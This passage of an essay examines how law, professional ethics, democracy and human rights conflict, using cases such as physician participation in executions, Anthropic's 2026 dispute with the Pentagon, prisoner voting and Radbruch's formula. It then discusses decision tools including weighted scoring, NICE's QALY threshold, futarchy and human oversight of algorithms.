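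Critics also say that human rights reflect Western ideas about the individual. The Commission was too quick to claim that its humanist principle "now enjoys universal consensus", especially as it had just admitted that the aviation judgment was controversial in Germany itself. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, 48 countries voted for it, none voted against and eight abstained, but much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. However, diplomats and thinkers from China, Lebanon and India helped to draft it, and people under many governments have since used it against their rulers. The criticism is stronger against particular interpretations than against the basic rights. People can object to being tortured without being individualists, and a country could reject the German view of hijacked planes and still accept the ban on torture.

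The hardest objection to answer is that rights are weak. They depend on courts, so they share the law's problems of delay and cost. The SyRI law took effect in 2014, and the court struck it down only in 2020, after organisations with lawyers had sued. Still, a lawsuit can have some effect before the court rules. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that pressure from the case led several municipalities, including Rotterdam, to stop using SyRI in 2019. The government didn't appeal the judgment. The parents in the childcare scandal had rights under the same Convention, but for years no court used them to stop the demands.

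## When law, professional duty, majorities and rights disagree

In the Dutch childcare scandal, judges put a strict statute before the parents' human rights for years. Such conflicts aren't rare, because law, professional ethics, democracy and human rights developed separately and nobody designed them to agree. People have often argued that one should prevail over another.

### Doctors and executions

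California planned to execute Michael Morales on 21 February 2006 for murdering a 17-year-old girl, Terri Winchell. The first of the state's three drugs was meant to make the prisoner unconscious, the second paralysed him, and the third stopped his heart. If the first drug failed, he could be in agony and unable to show it. Records of earlier executions suggested that some prisoners had kept breathing longer than they should have. The US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments, so a federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, gave the state a choice between using only an anaesthetic and having a qualified person check that Morales was unconscious before he got the other drugs.

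The state found two anaesthetists. Shortly before the execution, an appeals court said their role included intervening if Morales woke up, which would have meant giving him more of the drug. They withdrew, saying this would be unethical. The state then decided to use only an anaesthetic, but Fogel required a licensed professional to inject it, and the state couldn't find one in time. It called off the execution, and California has not executed anyone since.

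The American Medical Association allows a doctor to treat a condemned prisoner's anxiety at the prisoner's request, and to certify his death once somebody else has declared it. A doctor may not give the drugs, monitor the prisoner during the execution or advise on the method. The usual reason is that patients can trust doctors only if doctors don't use their skills against people on someone else's orders. For a 2006 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the surgeon Atul Gawande interviewed doctors who had taken part in executions. One compared a condemned man to a patient with a terminal illness, whom a doctor shouldn't abandon. The comparison is weak, because a doctor who takes part in an execution helps cause the death, which a doctor treating cancer does not. But if an execution will happen anyway, the prisoner may well be better off with an anaesthetist present.

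Supporters of the death penalty can also complain that two anaesthetists, whose names the state kept secret, stopped a punishment that lawmakers had enacted. But the anaesthetists had only refused to act themselves. Their refusal blocked the punishment because nobody else qualified would take their place.

Lawmakers and judges have since tried to settle whether the law or professional ethics prevails. In North Carolina, the medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took part in executions, but the state's supreme court held in 2009 that the board had exceeded its powers, because a statute required a doctor to be present. In 2016, California's voters approved a measure that stops licensing bodies from punishing health workers who help with executions. Both decisions put the law above the profession's power to punish, but neither forces any doctor to take part. Justice Samuel Alito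 gave professional ethics more weight in 2008, when the US Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's similar method, arguing that courts must consider objections to an execution method in light of the ethical rules that keep medical professionals from taking part. On that view, a private association's code helps to determine what a constitutional right requires.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

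In 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. Defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Department always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept those two.

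Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also said that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. According to the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Department's position was that it, rather than a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

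On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that might compromise government technology, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Formal designations followed on 3 March under two statutes.

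Anthropic challenged them in two courts, a federal district court in California and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the statutes define the risk differently:

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
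| What they might do | Sabotage the system, add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage the product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Did the government violate free speech? | Yes, it retaliated against criticism | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Department could choose any supplier it liked, but found that the government had set out to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed to evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. Hegseth had talked of using a law that would treat Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Department's negotiator wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here."

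The appeals court majority in Washington had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that these would block work it considered necessary and authorised. That fear makes sense because an army needs to know before a battle what its equipment will do. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

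The Department may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work, while the California court's ruling against the wider measures also stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company says the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant one (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

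### Conscience or private power

Neither ruling decides whether Anthropic was right to refuse. Amodei appealed to conscience, much as the anaesthetists did, and partly to competence. He said the limits came from knowing how Claude fails, which is roughly how a pharmacist justifies withholding a dangerous dose. Anthropic also offered to help the Department switch to another supplier. But no board licenses AI companies, and no body of peers could have disciplined Anthropic for giving in. It wrote the limits itself and had already agreed to drop others. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and Catholic theologians argued that its position conforms with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). This support suggests that the limits aren't peculiar to one company, but it doesn't make them a professional code.

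The limit on surveillance depends less on technical knowledge. If the law hasn't kept up with AI, Congress can change it, and a company has no special standing to say how. Anthropic may still decline to help, as a printer may decline to print a pamphlet he finds repugnant, but then it is acting on political conviction rather than expertise.

The Department had other suppliers, as Hegseth said, so Anthropic could withhold its own product but couldn't prevent the policy. Hegseth's complaint about a veto would be strongest if the Department had depended on Claude as contact-tracing apps depended on Apple and Google. If every leading developer kept the same two limits, they would in effect be making the policy together. The Department's negotiator, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call it in real time to ask for exceptions. That would be closer to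 a veto, since an officer might have to wait for a company's permission during an operation. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

The Department's demand for "all lawful uses" also has a weakness. Officials are the first to judge what is lawful, often in secret, and people can't challenge surveillance they don't know about. A statute on these two uses would have a better claim to settle the matter than a company's terms or a contract clause. The D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA may reach well beyond Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* predicts that the government could use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

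### Prisoners' votes and judicial review

In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for John Hirst, a British prisoner who wanted to vote. It held that Britain's ban violated the right to free elections because it covered all convicted prisoners, whatever they had done. In 2011 Members of Parliament voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban. The dispute ended in 2018, when the Council of Europe accepted a minor change that let some prisoners on temporary release vote.

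Jeremy Waldron would generally side with parliaments in such disputes. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he limits his argument to societies with working elections and courts, where most people care about rights but disagree in good faith about what they require. For those societies, he argues roughly as follows:

1. People need a common answer to their disagreement about rights, so they must choose a procedure without assuming that one side is correct.
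2. It isn't clear that courts give better answers. Judges spend much of their time on precedent and the wording of old documents, while legislators can discuss the moral issue directly.
3. Legislatures are clearly fairer, because citizens elect their members and can remove them. Judges also settle disagreements among themselves by majority vote, but give ordinary citizens no part in it.
4. So courts shouldn't be able to strike down statutes.

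The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this picture of democracy. His argument in *Freedom's Law* (1996) can be put in similar form:

1. Democracy means government that treats every member of the community with equal concern and respect, and majority voting is only a means to this.
2. A majority's decisions therefore have democratic authority only under certain conditions, such as free speech and equal political standing.
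3. When a law violates those conditions, a court that strikes it down takes nothing from democracy.
4. Which institution should decide whether a law violates them depends on which is likely to decide well, and in some countries that may be a court.

Dworkin's third step works only when the court is right. He accepts that a mistaken judgment damages democracy, but says a mistaken statute damages it just as much. Waldron's best answer is the one he gave Beitz, that citizens disagree about which results are mistaken. Dworkin's supporters often add that a majority shouldn't judge its own case. But when the question is what rights everybody has, nobody is a complete outsider, and judges who rule on the limits of their own power aren't neutral either.

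The British ban is a hard case for Waldron because the prisoners could not vote for the MPs who kept it. His argument assumes that people can take part in the decision as equals, and here the decision was about who could take part. Waldron could reply that someone has to decide whether criminals should lose the vote, and that MPs can discuss it in good faith. That seems right, but it doesn't give a prisoner much reason to accept the result. His argument is more persuasive on matters such as welfare spending, at least if the people affected can vote and find allies.

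Britain's Human Rights Act of 1998 offers a compromise. A court can declare that a statute violates human rights, but the statute stays in force until Parliament changes it. A Scottish court made such a declaration about the ban on prisoners voting in 2007. Parliament could still keep the ban, but from then on it had to defend it against a public ruling.

### When a valid law is extremely unjust

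In 1944 a German soldier on leave criticized Hitler to his wife. She reported him because she wanted to be rid of him. A military court sentenced him to death, though the authorities eventually sent him back to the front. After the war, German prosecutors charged her with unlawfully depriving him of his liberty. She answered that her husband had broken a law that was in force at the time.

In 1946, Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher and former justice minister whom the Nazis had removed from his university post, proposed a way to deal with such laws. He argued that officials should ordinarily apply a valid statute even if it is unjust, because people need law they can rely on. But if the statute's conflict with justice becomes intolerable, it must give way to justice. He also held that a statute is not law if its makers deliberately rejected equality, which he considered the core of justice.

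The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticised this approach in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. He believed, from a mistaken report of the case, that a court had convicted the wife by declaring the Nazi law void. Hart thought a law could be valid and still too wicked to obey. If Germans wanted to punish her, he argued, they should have passed a retroactive statute and admitted that they were choosing the lesser of two evils. He thought that saying the old law had never been law would hide the harm involved in that choice.

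Lon Fuller replied in the same issue that Hart had assumed the Nazis had a legal system, although they used secret laws, passed retroactive ones and let judges ignore statutes when it suited the party. A government that does this often enough stops governing by law, so citizens lose their ordinary reason for obeying. Like Hart, Fuller would have preferred a retroactive statute in the informer's case, so they disagreed more about why the Nazi decrees failed than about what to do with her. Fuller's argument doesn't help with a monstrous law that meets all eight of his requirements for law.

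German courts later used Radbruch's idea against East German border guards. In 1984 two guards shot a 20-year-old, Michael-Horst Schmidt, as he climbed the Berlin Wall on a ladder. East German law allowed guards to shoot in such cases. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the guards' convictions, partly because a law that let the state kill unarmed people for trying to leave was intolerably unjust. The guards received suspended sentences. Hart's worry applies here, since young soldiers were punished for doing what their state had permitted and praised. But Robert Alexy, who defends Radbruch's view, has pointed out that officials who expect a later court to apply it have a reason to refuse terrible orders now.

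Radbruch deliberately set the threshold high, so his formula leaves most unjust laws valid. The Dutch rules on childcare benefits ruined families, but hardly anyone would call them as unjust as a licence to shoot people at a border. Whoever applies the formula must also make a moral judgment about what is "intolerable". An engineer who wants a system to follow the law except when the law is extremely unjust would have to decide where extreme injustice begins.

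### Which country's law

In 2000, two French groups sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. French law made it a crime to display such items for sale, while the US Constitution protected the site's right to show them. Yahoo said it couldn't tell which visitors were French. Experts told the French judge that internet addresses would identify about 70 percent of French visitors, and he ordered the company to block them or pay 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo challenged the order in a California court, where Jeremy Fogel, the judge who later heard Morales's case, held in 2001 that American courts could not enforce it. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006 without deciding whether he was right.

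The experts could estimate how well Yahoo could locate its users, but they could not determine whose law should apply to them. An AI system designed to obey the law faces the same problem. Kolt and colleagues say it could follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people affected by its actions live. They suggest that once someone has chosen among these rules, location data and up-to-date databases of local law could help the system apply the chosen one. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make that choice.

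The obvious rules for deciding which laws a chatbot should follow all have serious drawbacks. If it obeyed the strictest law everywhere, Thailand's ban on insulting its king could stop a historian in Norway from getting help with a biography. If it followed the law of the user's country, it would help a dissident in one country and refuse her in another, where she may need more help. Sometimes no answer complies with every law, as when one country orders a company to hand over messages and another forbids it. Lawyers have rules for choosing between legal systems, but those rules are part of national law and differ from one country to the next. A developer could tell the chatbot to ignore laws that violate human rights, which many people would welcome, but the company would then be deciding which governments' laws deserve obedience.

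### Whether the conflicts make the four systems useless

A sceptic could conclude that law, professional ethics, democracy and human rights are no better than the technical tools at settling moral questions. A judge can't derive from the law alone whether a grossly unjust statute should bind her, just as a cost-benefit analyst can't derive the right weight for a life from data. Ranking the systems would not remove the difficulty, because whoever applied the ranking would have much of the power it was supposed to distribute. If human rights always came first, someone would still have to decide whether prisoners have a right to vote, a question on which British MPs and European judges disagreed. Putting majorities first would still require a decision about who may vote.

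This conclusion goes too far, partly because the systems disagree less often than famous cases suggest. Law, professional ethics and human rights all forbid a council to frame an innocent woman for fraud, and most voters would be appalled, so nobody needs the Supreme Court to decide the question. Disagreement can also be useful. Morales could use the Constitution to challenge California's method of execution, and a doctor can use her professional code to challenge an order from her employer. If a single authority made every final decision, people would have no way to appeal when it was wrong.

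The stronger reply is that these systems let people keep arguing after a decision. Henderson's dissent gives Anthropic's lawyers reasoning to use in their next appeal, and the Pentagon's lawyers can answer it. British MPs could revisit whether prisoners can vote after any election. People can object to a risk score's goal only if someone outside the tool gives them a way to do so. Appeals do have to end, and Justice Robert Jackson admitted in 1953 that the Supreme Court was infallible only because it was final. But even after a final decision, people can change the law for future cases.

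Anthropic can afford to use these procedures, unlike most of Robodebt's victims, but a ruling can still come too late to prevent harm. In March 2026 the Department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, and that period ended before the D.C. Circuit ruled. A later victory could let the company compete for the work again, but a successful appeal cannot help a prisoner who has already been executed.

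## How tools can improve a decision and leave the moral choice to others

Appeals can come too late, so it helps if people know what they disagree about before they decide. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard round-nosed bullet, which sometimes failed to stop an attacker, with a hollow-point bullet that expands on impact. Opponents said it would cause terrible wounds, and a proposed law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned it. Experts on each side argued for or against particular bullets. Officials had to choose between the experts without knowing which of their claims were about ballistics and which were opinions about policing.

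The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the two. As they described in *Science* in 1976, they split the decision into three steps:

1. City officials judged imaginary bullets, which showed how much weight they gave to stopping power, the severity of injuries and the danger to bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated real bullets on the same three scales, without saying which one the city should buy.
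3. A weighted sum combined the weights with the ratings.

Let S, I and B be a bullet's ratings for stopping power, injury and bystanders. A higher rating is always better, so a bullet that causes milder injuries has a higher I. With weights that add up to 1,

Score = w_S × S + w_I × I + w_B × B

Here are three bullets with invented ratings out of 10:

| Bullet | S | I | B | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 |
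|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old round-nose | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Hollow point the police want | 8 | 2 | 7 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Third bullet | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6.1 |

An official who weights the three scales equally would choose the third bullet, but one who cares mostly about stopping power would choose the hollow point. Neither has any reason to keep the old bullet, because the third is better on all three scales.

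When Denver was choosing a new police bullet, Hammond and Adelman gave equal weight to stopping power, severity of injury and bystander safety. They found a bullet that did better than the old one on all three and caused milder injuries than the one the police had asked for. The city council accepted it, and the police started using it.

The method worked partly because a good compromise existed. If the city could have bought only the first two bullets in the table, the officials would still have had to argue about weights, but they would have known what they were arguing about.

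The score also compared only bullets. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* (Dobbyn, Bruchey and Shubin, 1975), a study for the US Justice Department, found that officers could increase stopping power by aiming slightly higher than the usual point on a practice target and by shooting more accurately. A city could therefore get some of the stopping power it wanted through training. It could also restrict when officers may shoot, which might protect suspects more than any change of bullet.

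The technical ratings also depended on value judgments. Dobbyn and colleagues complained that emotion had replaced reason in these disputes, and wrote that the choice of cartridge "hangs on the answers to technical questions". But to measure stopping power, they asked medical experts to ignore pain and judge which wounds would instantly disable an armed attacker who believes he will die unless he keeps fighting. That scenario is sensible for protecting officers, but police also shoot people in other situations. Dobbyn and colleagues also recommended choosing bullets for their effectiveness against criminals and for public safety. This left out how badly the bullet injures the suspect, which was one of Denver's three concerns.

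Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, used Denver as an example of what equal weights can do. He argued that experts are good at choosing what information to look for but bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on features that the same doctors had recorded did. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings. Giving equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of a student's college produced a correlation of 0.48, although the committee's figure covers only 23 students.

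This is a good reason to let a formula do the adding up, but it doesn't show that equal weights are fair. Students with good grades tend to have good test scores, so changing the weights doesn't change the ranking much. The faculty's later ratings also show how well the formula worked. In Denver's dispute, officials feared that more stopping power would mean worse injuries. No later event could prove that one set of weights was right. Equal weights were a political compromise, which a city council is entitled to make.

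### The price of a year of health in England

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) divides up its work in a similar way. It recommends about 70 treatments a year, and the National Health Service (NHS) must fund them, normally within three months. NICE measures a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in perfect health or an equivalent mixture of longer and better life. It then works out what each extra QALY costs:

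Cost per QALY = (cost of new treatment − cost of current treatment) / (QALYs from new treatment − QALYs from current treatment)

Suppose, with invented figures, that patients on the current treatment live for four years at 55 percent of full health, which is 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 QALYs. A new drug gives them five years at 70 percent, or 3.5 QALYs, and costs £41,600 more per patient. The drug adds 1.3 QALYs, so each extra QALY costs £41,600 / 1.3 = £32,000.

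DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) describes the old rules, under which a drug normally had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY. Between £20,000 and £30,000, a committee also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation, and above £30,000 the drug was not cost-effective. The hypothetical drug would have failed under these rules. In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000, so a committee could now approve the same drug.

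Someone also has to decide what counts as 55 percent of full health. NICE is replacing weights based on data from the 1990s. The new weights will come from asking 1,200 members of the public to judge different states of health, according to NICE's *Changes to cost effectiveness threshold next steps* (2025).

Since 2022, NICE has given extra weight to QALYs for the most severe illnesses, multiplying them by 1.2 or 1.7. If the invented drug qualified for the lower multiplier, its benefit would count as 1.56 QALYs and its cost per QALY would fall to about £26,700. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because companies find it hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for so few patients. These difficulties explain why the drugs cost more, but a woman with a common disease could still ask why the NHS will pay so much less for a year of her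 health.

For more than a decade from 2002, NICE sought advice on such questions from a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public, but made the final decisions itself. The Council discussed general principles, not individual drugs. In 2006 most of its members supported a "rule of rescue" for exceptional cases, under which the NHS would sometimes pay more to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. NICE decided against the rule because other patients might then go without care.

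For most of NICE's history, no elected politician chose its main cost-effectiveness threshold. It had no explicit threshold when it began in 1999. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Impact assessment NICE regulations cost effectiveness threshold*, the range it adopted in 2004 reflected what its committees had already been approving. This made its later decisions more consistent with its earlier ones, but didn't show that the earlier ones were right.

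In December 2025 the UK agreed to raise NICE's threshold in return for a zero US tariff on its pharmaceuticals, as Pulse Today's *UK-US price deal sees increase to NICE threshold on new medicines* reports. Ministers then gave themselves the power to set it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) calls the threshold "a matter of public policy". Of the 203 responses to the government's consultation, 76 percent opposed ending NICE's duty to consult on changes that ministers order. The government ended the duty anyway, arguing that NICE couldn't meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to elected ministers.

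Ministers have a better claim than NICE to decide how much taxpayers spend on drugs, and NICE says so. But they agreed on the answer with another government before they asked the public who should decide. A parliamentary question of 26 March 2026 was about how Parliament and the public would scrutinise changes to the threshold. NICE was already using the new range when a minister replied on 16 April, as Parallel Parliament's *Medical Treatments* (2026) records. The new number also combines how much ministers think a year of health is worth with how much they were willing to pay to avoid a tariff, and nobody can tell the two apart.

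The change may harm patients who need something other than a new drug. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds*, several health economists said that more spending on drugs would leave less for other care. The deal may cost the NHS about £3 billion. Bangor University's *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong* (2026) cites research from York that the same money could produce 618,000 QALYs if spent on prevention, about three times as many as treatment would produce. Each QALY would cost roughly £4,900 through prevention and £14,600 through treatment. If the NHS cut ordinary treatment to pay for the invented drug, other patients would lose about 2.2 QALYs for each one gained.

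NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year because of the change. The patients who get these medicines will know they have benefited, and the companies that sell them have strong reasons to argue for their approval. But a patient whose physiotherapy clinic closes may never connect the closure with the threshold.

Some respondents asked ministers to take control of NICE's discount rate as well as its threshold. Ministers declined, and the government says it left NICE's methods alone to protect its independence. But the discount rate is as much a value input as the threshold, so the government's line between policy and method doesn't separate values from facts. It does limit ministers' influence over individual decisions, because the Department of Health and Social Care kept a rule that they may not tell NICE what to recommend. A minister can raise the price that the NHS will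 pay for every drug, but can't order NICE to approve one made in his constituency.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson would divide up the work of a whole government. In 2000 he proposed a system called futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". It would work roughly like this:

1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which might combine income, health, leisure and the state of the environment.
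2. Somebody proposes a policy.
3. Traders bet on how high welfare will be if the policy passes, and separately on how high it will be if the policy fails. The market cancels and refunds all bets on whichever option the country doesn't take.
4. If traders clearly expect more welfare with the policy than without it, the policy becomes law. Officials later measure welfare and settle the remaining bets.

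Suppose the measure runs from 0 to 100, and traders expect 62 if the country bans diesel cars and 60 if it doesn't, so the ban becomes law. A trader who loves diesel cars could have bet on a low score under the ban, but she would expect to lose money unless she believed that forecast. Voters face no such loss for wishful thinking. Rich traders might try to push the price towards the result they want, but Hanson replies that this gives better-informed traders a chance to profit by pushing it back. In a laboratory market that he and two colleagues ran, manipulators didn't make the prices less accurate.

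One difficulty is that people often learn what they value by seeing what they would have to give up for it. Citizens might choose a measure that gives income a lot of weight, then discover that it favors closing rural hospitals. Their representatives could amend the measure, as Hanson intends, but if they did so whenever they disliked a result, they would be voting on policies again.

Values also get into the factual half. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, points out that it is very hard to show that something has no effect, even when the claim is that five gallons of apple juice a year are harmful. If a welfare measure includes deaths from pollution, officials must decide how much evidence they need to count one, which is the problem of inductive risk again. Traders would then bet on what the officials will count. According to a book summary from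 Carleton University, treating facts and values as neatly separate can lead to the "clandestine smuggling of moral values" into analysis.

Another problem is that the bets are about what will happen if a policy passes, which may differ from what the policy will cause. A country might buy emergency grain mostly when a famine is coming. Traders would then expect low welfare in years when it buys grain, even if the grain saves thousands of lives. Hanson's remedies include making a few decisions at random, so that those decisions don't depend on whether a famine is coming. This should work, but a government would sometimes have to decide by lottery not to buy emergency grain.

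Futarchy also needs outside safeguards. If framing Maria, the innocent claimant, would raise national welfare slightly, traders would correctly predict this and the policy would pass unless a court could block it. Futarchy seems better suited to groups with one shared, measurable goal. MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation, has used it to choose between proposals by their expected effect on a token's price.

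### What better predictions have achieved

A tool can help a great deal when people agree on what it should predict. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues published a study of bail in New York City. When judges there decided whether to release defendants before trial, the law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. The team trained a model to predict that risk from several hundred thousand past cases.

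The researchers couldn't compare the model with the judges directly, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. But some judges are stricter than others, even though they get similar cases. So the researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, and had the model pick the riskiest ones to jail until as many people were jailed as under a stricter judge. They could then count how many of the remaining defendants had missed court.

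"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions," a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City, estimates that judges could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people if they followed a model that predicts which defendants will miss court. With the same predictions, they could instead cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent without more missed dates. The predictions can't determine which result is better, and a legislature has a much stronger claim to make that choice than the people who trained the model.

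These figures come from a simulation in which everybody followed the model, which real judges may not do. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring its judges to consult a risk score. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found only a small increase in releases afterward, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

The randomised trial by Grimon and Mills is better evidence of what happens when people use a tool. Chance determined whether child-protection workers saw a risk score when they discussed a report. Children whose reports came with a score had roughly 30 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, and racial gaps in contact with child protection narrowed. The workers didn't just follow the score, and notes of their discussions suggest that it let them concentrate on other details of the allegation. But the trial took place in one county and serious injuries are rare, so the true effect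 could be much smaller.

### When a human is only nominally in charge

Kentucky's judges ignored their tool too much, but many people rely on such tools too much. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of them. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, such as spotting a tool's mistakes. He also thought such policies could do harm, because an agency can adopt a bad tool and then point to the employee who reviews its output. Green would require agencies to justify using a tool at all, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, before a democratic body approves its use.

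A 2024 meta-analysis supports part of his case. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required choosing between options. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but people tended to make the AI's results worse when the AI was better.

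Both findings can be true. Suppose a tool gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and a doctor 80 percent. If she replaces its answer with her own in one case in five, and picks those cases no better than at random, together they are right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88 percent of the time, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the tool alone. To do better than the tool, she has to know when it is likely to be wrong.

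Trials with chatbots have since given mixed results. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, doctors with training in AI diagnosed cases with a chatbot's help. Those whose advice included deliberate errors scored about 14 percentage points lower than those whose advice was correct. In Nairobi, Penda Health and OpenAI tested an assistant that warned clinicians only when it detected a possible mistake. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, but patients didn't report clearly better outcomes.

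Companies have released better models than the ones in these trials. Better models give doctors fewer mistakes to copy, but a doctor who rarely sees a mistake may stop looking for them. The Nairobi design seems promising because the clinician thinks about the patient before the assistant interrupts.

The tasks in all these experiments had right answers, so the experiments measured whether people made a tool more accurate. But a person may also be involved because she is entitled to choose the standard for the decision. A hospital board that always accepts the tool's default has given up that choice without noticing, and an experiment on accuracy would not detect this.

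In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi criticise the popular argument that people and machines are "better together" because more information must be better than less. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this argument when it let a judge use a COMPAS score in sentencing, on the ground that the score made the judge's information more complete. Solove and Matsumi reply that people who are given numbers tend to neglect whatever is hard to measure. A judge who has a score for the risk of reoffending, but none for how prison would affect the defendant's children, may think less about the children as a result.

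They also hold that machines can't currently make moral judgements. That claim is harder to defend than it was in 2024, because people rate chatbots' moral advice highly. But even if a chatbot reasons well about the defendant's children, the judge may see only the score.

### Showing the choice to those entitled to make it

An organisation engages in values laundering when it presents a contestable choice of values as a technical finding, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Austria's employment service, for example, planned to use a model to sort jobseekers into three groups by their chance of finding work, and to concentrate its support on the middle group. Even excellent predictions would not have implied that people with the worst prospects should get less help with training. A jobseeker who heard only that "the algorithm" had put her in the lowest group would have had trouble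 seeing that somebody had chosen to give that group less help.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, thinks AI could help to expose such choices. He describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but the experts' work is then too complicated for courts, legislators and the public to oversee. Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The procedures meant to help have become a burden. Changing one number in the latest US standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

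Caputo suggests that overseers could use AI to translate technical material and bring out the assumptions, evidence and trade-offs behind a decision. He combines this with three legal changes:

- An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it uses, which would record the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- If an update in effect changed the rule that a system applies, the agency would have to go through a legal process again.
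- Courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

The second change would be especially useful because a programmer can expose thousands more people to investigation in a minute by lowering a cut-off, while an official might need months to do the same through a written rule. The third has a weakness, because someone must choose the standards for the audit. Amsterdam could have passed an audit that used its own measure of fairness and failed one that used another. A court that deferred to the audit might never consider which measure the city should have used.

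For a hospital board choosing a triage rule, a useful analysis might fit in a small table. With invented figures for one year:

| Rule | Deaths avoided | Years of life saved | Share of beds for patients over 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 40 | 500 | 52% |
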